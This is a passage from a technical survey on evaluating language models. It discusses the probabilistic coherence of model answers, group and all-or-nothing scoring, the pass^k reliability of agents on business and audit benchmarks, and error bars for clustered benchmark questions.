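The same model can also look coherent or incoherent depending on the prompt. Irrelevant details raised the betting profit up to tenfold. A news headline about the company also raised it, as did telling the model to first count how often past returns fell in each range. Giving the model those counts lowered it.

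Another source of variation is how the evaluator obtains the probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, studied Jev, a commercial model that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. Their 160 items each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked ten questions about each item. Nine asked, for each label, whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied, and the tenth asked which of the three was correct.

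The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 0.293 when Li and colleagues used the probability that the first word of its answer was "yes", and 0.122 when they asked the model to state a probability. The two methods also erred in opposite directions. Judged by its first word, Qwen leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and towards "yes" for both in 4. Judged by its stated probabilities, it leaned towards "no" for both in 10 pairs and "yes" for both in 47. Since the model and the questions were the same, much of the incoherence must come from how the model's confidence was measured.

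Matta and colleagues built their July 2026 evaluation around this problem. They measure calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call usefulness, as well as two other families of properties. Structural properties are laws of probability such as those in the table. Faithfulness properties require that confidence stay the same when someone rewords the question or the answer. If a confidence estimate is faithful but breaks the laws of probability, the model is more plausibly at fault than the estimate.

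One study tested three estimates of a model's confidence in its answers, using a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The estimates were the probability the model stated for its answer, the probability it gave to "True" when asked to check the answer, and the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The entailment check used two-step questions, such as who is mayor of the city where a certain author was born. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so a model that has been told the city should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. When confidence was measured by agreement among the 16 attempts, the model was less confident about the second step than about the whole question 31% of the time.

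The other estimates did much better on some checks, with an entailment violation rate as low as 4.9%, but the model had reported near certainty almost everywhere, which satisfies these rules automatically. If every confidence is 1, then no confidence exceeds another, and the product of two confidences equals the third. Near certainty fails badly when the answers exclude one another. A model's confidence in all the different answers to one question should total 1, and here the total was off by about 5 for stated confidence and 4 for the true/false check. The sampling estimate always passes that test because shares of 16 attempts add up to 1. Each estimate therefore passes at least one check automatically, and it takes several checks to show which ones.

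The 31% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 16 attempts give a noisy estimate. Suppose a model is certain of the first step and has an 80% chance of giving its preferred answer to the second. Its true confidence is then 0.8 for both the whole question and the second step, which is coherent. Two independent samples of 16 would still show higher confidence in the whole question about 41% of the time. The conjunction result is harder to attribute to noise, because the average gap was 0.257 and sampling noise in the same example would produce a gap of about 0.11. Matta and colleagues respond to the concern about noise by pointing out that going from 4 to 16 attempts increased the models' measured sensitivity to rewording, but that is a different property and doesn't settle how many of the entailment violations are real.

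### Contradictions that survive rewording

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) asks the same questions in several wordings to separate noise from stable contradiction. It tests whether a model's answers obey the law of total probability when the model has to infer something hidden. In one item, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model has to say how likely the plant is to close, how likely a certain newspaper is to be a careful source, and how likely closure is if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the correct probabilities of closure are 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

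A model is coherent if its direct answer matches the figure that its other answers imply, even if these numbers are wrong. Potash measures the gap between the two in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

The model answers some items under three wordings. Gaps of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 on an item show that its answers are unstable but not consistently contradictory, while gaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 show a contradiction that rewording doesn't remove. The variance of the gaps within each item gives an estimate, σ², of the rewording noise. Averaging three wordings still leaves noise with variance σ²/3. Potash therefore squares each item's average gap, takes the mean over items, subtracts σ²/3, and reports the square root as the persistent gap.

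| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Rank correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
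| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The two best models are off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap and similar rewording noise, but Gemini's persistent gap is more than twice GLM's. Asking several times and averaging would reduce GLM's incoherence, which is mostly noise, but would leave more of Gemini's. This contrast is tentative because the intervals for the two models overlap. Averaging would not be enough for the four models whose interval excludes zero (GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku). A fixed correction wouldn't help much either, because the persistent gaps are in different directions on different items.

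These models now do well on simple coherence checks. Their probabilities for a hidden fact and its alternatives add up to almost exactly 1, and they are nearly coherent on items that give every number and require only a calculation. The gaps are large when the evidence is verbal and the conclusion depends on several claims at once, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek used almost 17,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with 400 to 500 for GPT and Opus, and when one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. However, Matta and colleagues had found that asking the much weaker LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step cut its conjunction gap from 0.244 to 0.144, so reasoning may help only up to a point.

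### Does incoherence reveal bad answers?

Coherence tests would be most valuable if they could find wrong answers before anyone knows the right ones. Across models, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock data, the rank correlation between betting profit and Brier score was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation between the combined betting measure and the Brier score of 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from news articles. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had slightly lower correlations with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

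The correlation between rule violations and the Brier score varied greatly from check to check. For the conditional probability rule, it was 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. A correlation across models may only mean that better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

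Potash's correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 are more informative because they compare answers from the same model. A model's direct answers were two to five times further from the truth when the gap was above 0.5 than when it was at most 0.1. But Potash acknowledges that some of this relation is mechanical. The gap is the distance between two estimates of the same probability, so it can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth. If the estimates are 1 apart in log-odds, at least one must be wrong by 0.5 or more.

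This alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the gap and the direct answer's error if the two estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size. That is not far below the observed range, but the comparison is only a rough guide because the errors in the study were not independent: most gaps were much smaller than the errors. Difficulty probably explains some of the rest, since items with full numerical information produced both small gaps and small errors. The gap can still serve as a warning of error even if these factors explain the correlation, but it isn't evidence that incoherence results from a deeper defect in the model's beliefs.

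A warning also doesn't show which answer to change. When a model's two estimates were far apart, the one constructed from its other answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. Across all items, the constructed estimate was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so replacing direct answers with constructed ones would usually make them worse.

Paleka and colleagues tried to repair forecasts by having GPT-4o-mini answer related questions and then adjusting its answers until they agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. This is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees that some repair lowers the total penalty across all the related questions, but not the penalty on the original question alone. For example,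 changing the probabilities of A and not-A from 0.7 each to 0.5 each makes the answer about A worse if A is true.

A model can score well on coherence without having accurate beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A forecaster who assigns a probability of 50% to every claim passes the negation, rewording and total probability checks. If developers trained a model on a few such checks, it could become coherent without gaining any knowledge.

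### Do a model's answers express one set of beliefs?

Two people can disagree about whether it will rain without either being inconsistent. A coherence test therefore assumes that all of a model's answers come from a single source whose beliefs should fit together, and this assumption is disputed.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Suppose that a model gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to not-A in half of all conversations, and 0.1 to A and 0.9 to not-A in the other half. It is coherent within every conversation. But if an evaluator asks about A in one conversation and not-A in another, half the time she will get incoherent answers, either 0.9 for both or 0.1 for both. Over many conversations, the answers average 0.5 for each, which is coherent. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing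 coherence only within that role, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Economists can pay people for honest forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it. They suggest looking inside the model for a representation that works like belief, and they set four standards for one, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on matters where the model ought to know the truth, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used in determining what the model writes.

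Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is too weak, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true. Accuracy alone is also too weak. Researchers had trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. On one set of common facts, a probe was right more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had been detecting something that went along with truth only in the original sentences.

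In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas. In one area, the question was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. They requested 16 different responses for each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. For the most capable models, this number could rank the responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

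This supports saying that a model has beliefs about a single event. It is weaker evidence about whether a model has a coherent belief set, because all 16 responses concerned the same event and the study didn't ask about logically related ones. The method also allows some numerical inconsistency. A model could call an event 60% likely, turn down a bet that would be favourable at that probability, and still be predictable from one underlying number. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) observes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't quite obey the laws of probability. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's apparent beliefs change while it reasons, so the beliefs may sometimes belong to one run of the model rather than to the model in general.

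Another approach is to measure how well each of a model's beliefs holds up alongside the others, given that they are imperfectly coherent. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) takes consistent answers about neighbouring facts as a sign that a model understands a fact and hasn't merely memorized it. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) test a belief by supposing true, one at a time, every other statement that the model doesn't reject. They define the belief's stability as the proportion of these cases in which it stays above the threshold for belief. If a model believes that Oslo is in Norway but hasn't ruled out Sweden, supposing that Oslo is in Sweden may undermine its belief. Its belief that Paris is in France may be equally strong but have no such competing statement.

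Dies and colleagues used probes to estimate these probabilities in 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The estimates almost never satisfied the laws of probability exactly, but adjusting them, typically by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, would have made them do so. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more than equally strong but more stable ones when a user repeatedly disagreed, though the difference was clear in only 11 of the 36. Stability is not a merit in itself, since a false belief that no counterevidence can change is completely stable.

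An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by making a claim about answers instead of beliefs. People ask a model related questions in separate conversations, and if they combine the answers, a contradiction can mislead them whatever its source. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy, because averaging several answers will help if the model alternates between coherent views but not if it has one incoherent view.

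### Averages over larger items

Most of these scores are themselves averages. Paleka and colleagues add up betting profits across groups of questions, Li and colleagues average over pairs within each item and then over items, and Potash averages the gaps. In each case the pair or group has become the item, as in the example of Norway and Italy, so the total is additive again. (Giving credit only for a complete set of right answers enlarges the item in the same way.)

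The larger item has to include every answer in the relation that the evaluator wants to check. Suppose exactly one of three labels applies, and a model gives each label a probability of 0.38 and each negation 0.62. Each label and its negation add up to 1, so the model passes a test made of such pairs. But the three labels add up to 1.14 when they should add up to 1, and this error shows up only in an item that includes all three. Jev's average total is also 1.14.

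Treating the whole test as one item and computing a single betting profit for it can hide how many contradictions a model has. Under Andrews and Sarkar's cap on stakes, the profit for several unrelated groups is the largest profit from any one of them, because the bettor does best by staking everything on the worst group. A model with one bad contradiction in a hundred unrelated pairs would score the same as a model with a hundred equally bad ones. Averaging over pairs distinguishes the two models, which is a good reason to add scores across items once the items contain the relations that matter.

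The average still depends on how the evaluator scores each pair. The sum of Qwen's stated probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev, so Qwen does better if the evaluator counts those pairs. If the evaluator averages the gaps instead, Jev comes out ahead, because Qwen's misses were much larger when they happened.

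## Credit only when every answer in a group is right

A model can pass every coherence test even if all its answers are wrong. Some evaluators therefore group answers and give a point only when every answer in a group is right. A pharmacist who needs every fact about a drug might score a model this way.

Evaluators apply this rule to sets of nearly identical questions with different answers, to test whether a model understood the question or relied on a cue that happened to give the right answer. They also apply it to repeated attempts at one task, to test whether people can depend on the model.

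### Questions that differ in one detail

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of common sense, consists of twin sentences like these. A model that always picks the trophy gets one twin right without understanding either. *Back to Square One* (2021) proposed giving each group the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, so this model would get zero. A model could still get both twins right by luck if misleading cues happened to point to the right answer in each.

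*Winoground* (2022) applies the rule to images. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model rates how well each caption fits each image, and it earns the point only if it rates both correct pairings above both wrong ones. Random ratings succeed one time in six, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) notes, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four ratings rank the two correct pairings highest.

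Group scores can expose a model that hardly reacts to what changes between the questions in a group. *Lost with a Map* (2026) used pairs of conversations to test whether models know which value is currently valid. Qwen-7B-IT answered 43.4% of single questions correctly, but it got both questions right in only 2.7% of pairs. So it must have got exactly one right in about 81% of pairs. Llama-70B-IT got both right in 72% of pairs.

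In other tests, the pair score adds almost nothing to the two separate accuracies. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment. DeepSeek's accuracies on the two versions were 0.955 and 0.920. If its errors were independent, it would have got both right in 0.879 of pairs, and it actually did so in 0.877. The share of pairs with both answers right equals the product of the two accuracies plus the covariance between correctness on the two versions. Only the covariance depends on whether the model's correct answers fall in the same pairs. For every model in that comparison, the pair score was within 0.008 of the product.

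An additive score can also deny credit for constant answers. Suppose a test consists of pairs of yes/no questions whose right answers are opposite. Rescale accuracy so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. Then

rescaled accuracy = share of pairs both right − share of pairs both wrong

A model that always answers "yes" scores zero on both rescaled accuracy and the group rule. A model that flips a coin also has an expected rescaled accuracy of zero, but it gets both answers right in a quarter of pairs, so random guessing scores higher under the group rule. *ResidualAuth* (2026), which tests whether agents respect revocable permissions, scores pairs so that an agent that always allows or always refuses earns nothing. Most of this protection against constant answers comes from the balanced choice of items, which an evaluator could keep while scoring the answers one by one.

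NaturalBench asks yes/no questions about pairs of images, and the right answer to each question changes with the image. According to *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026), its default accuracy marks each answer separately. A model that ignores the images gets 50% on that measure. If credit requires answering two questions correctly for both images, that model gets zero, and random guessing passes one group in 16 on average.

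Group scores can also be too strict. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that Winoground's rule underestimates models. Suppose a model rates image 1 at 0.9 with its own caption and 0.7 with the other, and image 2 at 0.6 with its own caption and 0.3 with the other. It picks the right caption for each image but fails the item, because the second caption gets a higher rating with the wrong image (0.7) than with the right one (0.6). Zhu and colleagues instead add the ratings for each way of pairing the two images with the two captions. Here the correct pairing scores 1.5 and the incorrect one 1.0, so the model passes. This change raises GPT-4.1's score from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the estimated human score of 85.5%.

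The comparison with people is misleading, because matching raises the score for random guessing from one in six to one in two. If we rescale the scores so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, GPT-4.1 improves from 0.64 to 0.83, and the human group score is also 0.83. People would presumably gain from matching too. The matching score suits a user who has all the images and captions and knows they correspond one to one, but not someone who has a single picture.

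Some newer models still do badly on grouped sets. On *NormViz* (2026), a test of cultural norms with 21 vision-language models, Molmo 2 8B had a group accuracy of 5.0%. Its accuracy rose to 30.1% when it also received written descriptions of the images, so part of its difficulty was connecting pictures with words.

### Repeated attempts at one task

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The agents handled requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and had to follow the company's policies and leave its database in the right state. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was about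 25%.

Yao and colleagues recommend pass@k for programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working solution, and pass^k for work such as customer service, where consistency matters. If θ is a model's chance of success on a particular task and its attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average of θᵏ over tasks

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − θ)ᵏ over tasks

Suppose one model succeeds on each attempt at each task with probability 0.9, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both have an average success rate of 90%. The first model's pass^8, the chance that it passes all eight attempts at a task, is 0.9⁸ = 43%, while the second's is 90%. On pass@8, which requires only one success in eight attempts, the first model scores almost 100% and the second scores 90%.

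Let m be the average success rate and v the variance of θ across tasks. With two attempts, pass^2 is m² + v and pass@2 is 2m − m² − v. If two models have the same average, the one with the higher pass^2 therefore has a pass@2 that is lower by the same amount.

Real models differ in this way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each.

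| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed 1–19 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed every time, and GPT-5.4 had 61 more tasks that it passed at least once. The contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 is even larger.

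*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the average success rate to separate dependability from ability. If attempts are independent, this ratio is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all succeed if the first one does. For 20 attempts, the ratio calculated from the counts in the table is about 0.71 for Opus 5 and 0.39 for GPT-5.4.

With a limited number of attempts, raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If a model succeeds on six of eight attempts, those attempts form 28 possible pairs, of which 15 contain two successes. The unbiased estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while squaring the success rate gives 56%. The error can be larger when k is larger. Li and colleagues used this shortcut for their published pass^20 figures, which gives a score of 0.36 to a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts. They reported 30.6% for GPT-5.4, although it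 passed only 25.2% of tasks all 20 times.

### Are agents becoming more dependable?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had verified. They also reworded instructions, caused tool failures and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

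That score combines several properties. One is consistency of outcomes, measured by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. A rate of 0.9 gives 0.64, while 0 and 1 both give 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning, splits agreement across attempts into cases the model always gets right and cases where it repeats the same wrong answer.

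Rabanser and colleagues argue that a capable model will also be reliable only when its accuracy is near perfect, so below that level reliability needs to be measured separately. The table above supports them, since it shows large differences between models with nearly equal averages. But repeating tasks is less informative when nearly all of them are either far too hard or easy. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran small coding agents eight times on 128 tasks. The agents never solved 83 and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results.

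Newer benchmarks are harder than the original τ-bench. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) lets the simulated customer use tools too, so the agent has to guide someone else's actions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to search about 700 linked documents to answer banking customers. On the latter, the best models succeeded on about 25.5% of single attempts, and reliability fell sharply across repeated attempts.

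Results from accounting show how scores fall when checks are grouped by attempt, and attempts by document. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 45 audit documents to complete, with eight attempts at each. Professional auditors designed about ten checks per document. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, passed 95.8% of the checks, but it passed every check on only 69.2% of attempts, and on all eight attempts for 44.4% of the documents. Which figure matters depends on whether someone will correct the work, use it directly or rely on the agent repeatedly.

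### When a partly right group is worth nothing

Group credit measures the value of a set of answers if a partly right set is worthless to the user and the test groups match the groups met in use. Some software development comes close to meeting these conditions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents receive chains of 20 requests and have to complete the whole chain. Ten models completed, on average, about half of the 280 chains on the first attempt. If successes on individual requests were independent, an agent would need to complete about 97% of requests to do that well. But on the 44 chains that no model completed, models completed a median of 7 to 10 requests, and a developer might well have kept that work.

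Partial success is also useful in auditing. Auditors in the study by Huang and colleagues found that documents with lower partial credit generally needed more time and feedback to fix. They estimated that a person would take 2 to 12 hours per document, while agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes. An agent that gets nine of ten checks right could save a firm time if someone can find the mistake. If nobody will look for it, the all-or-nothing rule is more appropriate.

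Requiring every answer to be right reflects actual use least well when the group consists of repeated attempts at the same task. If eight customers ask for the same kind of refund, each needs one success, so the average success rate is enough for a company that wants as many satisfied customers as possible.

Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an agent that always fails on the same requests to one that fails unpredictably at the same rate. A company may face complaints if it refunds one customer but not another in the same position. Predictable failures are also easier to manage, because the company can send those requests to people. But pass^k doesn't identify which requests those are, so the company also needs the results for each task.

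Someone who can recognize failures and try again may prefer the other agent. If each independent attempt has a 90% chance of success, two attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. But failures can be hard to recognize. In an analysis of 79,853 failed attempts, Li and colleagues found that 81% ended normally after the agent changed something in the company's records. Retrying may also be impossible once the agent has made a wrong change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual estimates for pass@k and pass^k assume that earlier attempts leave outside systems unchanged for later ones.

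Developers sometimes also use pass@k when deciding whether to train a model further. A large gap between pass@k and the average success rate shows that the model can solve problems it doesn't solve consistently, which may encourage them to train it to solve those problems more often. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k doesn't predict performance after training or set a limit on it.

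The reason for scoring groups is different when the questions are minimally changed versions of each other. A right answer to one version may be perfectly useful to the person who asked, but it is weak evidence of understanding, so the evaluator gives credit only if the model answers every version correctly. It therefore matters less whether real users would ever ask more than one version.

### Group size, lost detail and noise

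A model with a 90% chance of success on every attempt passes both attempts in a group of two 81% of the time, all attempts in a group of eight 43% of the time, and all attempts in a group of twenty 12% of the time. The choice of group size can also change how models rank. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest average success rate of the 11 models in FinancialAuditBench, at 27.5%, but tied for third place on passing all eight attempts. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 43.6%. Evaluators should choose a group size that matches how people will use the model, and publish results for several sizes if they don't know.

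Group size also affects how large a difference looks. On *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, Opus led Gemini by 8 percentage points when credit required passing two attempts and by 24 points when it required passing all eight. Opus passed six tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini passed none, so the 24-point gap represents six tasks at four points each.

All-or-nothing credit discards most of what the evaluator observed. A task passed seven times out of eight counts the same as one never passed. In FinancialAuditBench, Kimi K3 passed 58% of the documents at least once in eight attempts, but none all eight times. GLM-5.2 had almost the same average and the same 58%, yet passed 16% of the documents every time. Publishing how many tasks had each number of successes, from zero to eight, would preserve these differences and let readers calculate both pass@k and pass^k. *Agent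 Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends keeping reliability measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

The lost detail makes estimates noisier. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and an evaluator runs 45 tasks eight times each. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the average and 7.4 points for the share of tasks passed all eight times. An improvement from 90% to 92% would raise the average by 2 points and that share by about 8. The larger gain offsets most, but not all, of the extra noise, so the average is still slightly better at detecting the improvement.

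### Steady progress that looks sudden

Requiring several right answers at once can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. If a task has ten independent steps and the chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 11%. At 95% per step, the chance of completing it is 60%.

Researchers have debated this effect since 2022, when some reported that larger language models suddenly acquired "emergent abilities" that smaller ones lacked. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that the three found mostly smooth improvement when they replotted results with continuous measures, but allowed that some sudden changes might be real.

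FinancialAuditBench is a recent example of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at five levels of reasoning effort. The last column below shows the share of checks passed, raised to the tenth power. This is roughly the share of documents expected to pass every check if each had ten equally difficult checks and errors were independent.

| Reasoning effort | Checks passed | Attempts passing every check | Expected from ten independent checks |
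|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85.7% | 23.6% | 21% |
| Medium | 91.0% | 43.6% | 39% |
| High | 92.7% | 55.0% | 47% |
| Extra high | 94.2% | 59.4% | 55% |
| Maximum | 95.8% | 71.1% | 65% |

The all-or-nothing rate triples while the share of checks passed rises by ten points, mostly because the chances of passing each check multiply. The gain is still real for a firm that can use only perfect documents, because it gets three times as many.

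Other jumps remain when researchers change the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Performance began to improve only after the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The threshold appeared in accuracy, in the probability assigned to the right answer and in the Brier score. Since the Brier score is continuous and adds up over questions, all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain the threshold.

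*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. Some jumps appear when researchers train models from different random starting points and the results fall into two clusters instead of spreading evenly. Partial credit can therefore give early warning of some sudden gains, but a model with a flat partial-credit score may still improve soon.

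## Correlated errors within one model and across models

Partial credit keeps detail that all-or-nothing marking discards, but some of that detail may be redundant. If ten checks on an audit document all depend on one figure, an agent that copies the figure correctly passes all ten, and the ten passes are little better evidence of skill than one. Similarly, when nine models agree in their judgment of an answer, they may all be making the same mistake. In both cases the evaluator needs to know how often errors occur together, which average scores don't show.

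### What clustered questions are worth

Suppose a test has n questions in equal groups of m. Each item score has variance σ², two scores from the same group have correlation ρ, and scores from different groups are uncorrelated. The total for one group then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ², so its variance is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

There are n/m groups. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

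(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the questions were independent, the variance of the mean score would be σ²/n. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish set out in a 1965 book on survey sampling. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is n when ρ is 0 and the number of groups when ρ is 1. In the earlier test of 100 questions in 20 groups, the model that got each group entirely right or entirely wrong had ρ = 1, a design effect of 5 and an effective sample size of 20. The standard deviation of its total was √5 times 4, or about 9.

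As before, the correlation leaves the expected average alone and changes only the variance, so a clustered benchmark is less precise than its number of questions suggests. (Test theory has a related assumption, local independence, that answers are unrelated once we know a person's ability.)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the standard correction from the social sciences to language model evaluations. It treats the questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For every pair of questions in the same group, the formula multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds these products to the usual variance. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, most products are positive and the error bar widens. The groups can differ in size.

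Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows the number of questions divided by the square of the widening.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Widening of the error bar | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
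| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise average by this measure. Miller concludes that the margins of error Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow. The correction is now easy to apply because *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software that estimates error bars by resampling whole groups.

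### 5,180 questions from 118 rules

Correcting for correlated errors can make a large difference, but the correction can easily go wrong. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns 118 rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about faults in industrial equipment such as boilers and chillers. Of these, 5,180 ask which maintenance action fits a set of sensor readings, or about 44 for each rule. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.896 within rules. This gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130, which widens the 95% interval for a model with 75% accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

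Other results in the same paper suggest that this correction is too strong. If ρ were near 0.9, a model with 75% accuracy would get almost all or almost none of the questions right on most rules, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across rules would be about 0.41. The actual standard deviation averages 0.222, and only 7.3% of rule-model pairs are entirely right or entirely wrong. De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals directly from each model's accuracy on each rule. These averaged ±4.1 points, 3.2 times as wide as the intervals that treat questions as independent. That ratio implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The 0.896 figure may instead describe how reliably 44 questions measure a model's accuracy on one rule, which would be about 0.9 if ρ were 0.2.

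Even the smaller correction makes the top of the ranking less certain. If the two leading models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise 15% of the time if the questions were independent, and 51% of the time if each rule counted as one observation. A rating based on head-to-head wins put Claude Opus 4.6 clearly ahead, but the rating's margin of error was calculated by resampling questions instead of rules.

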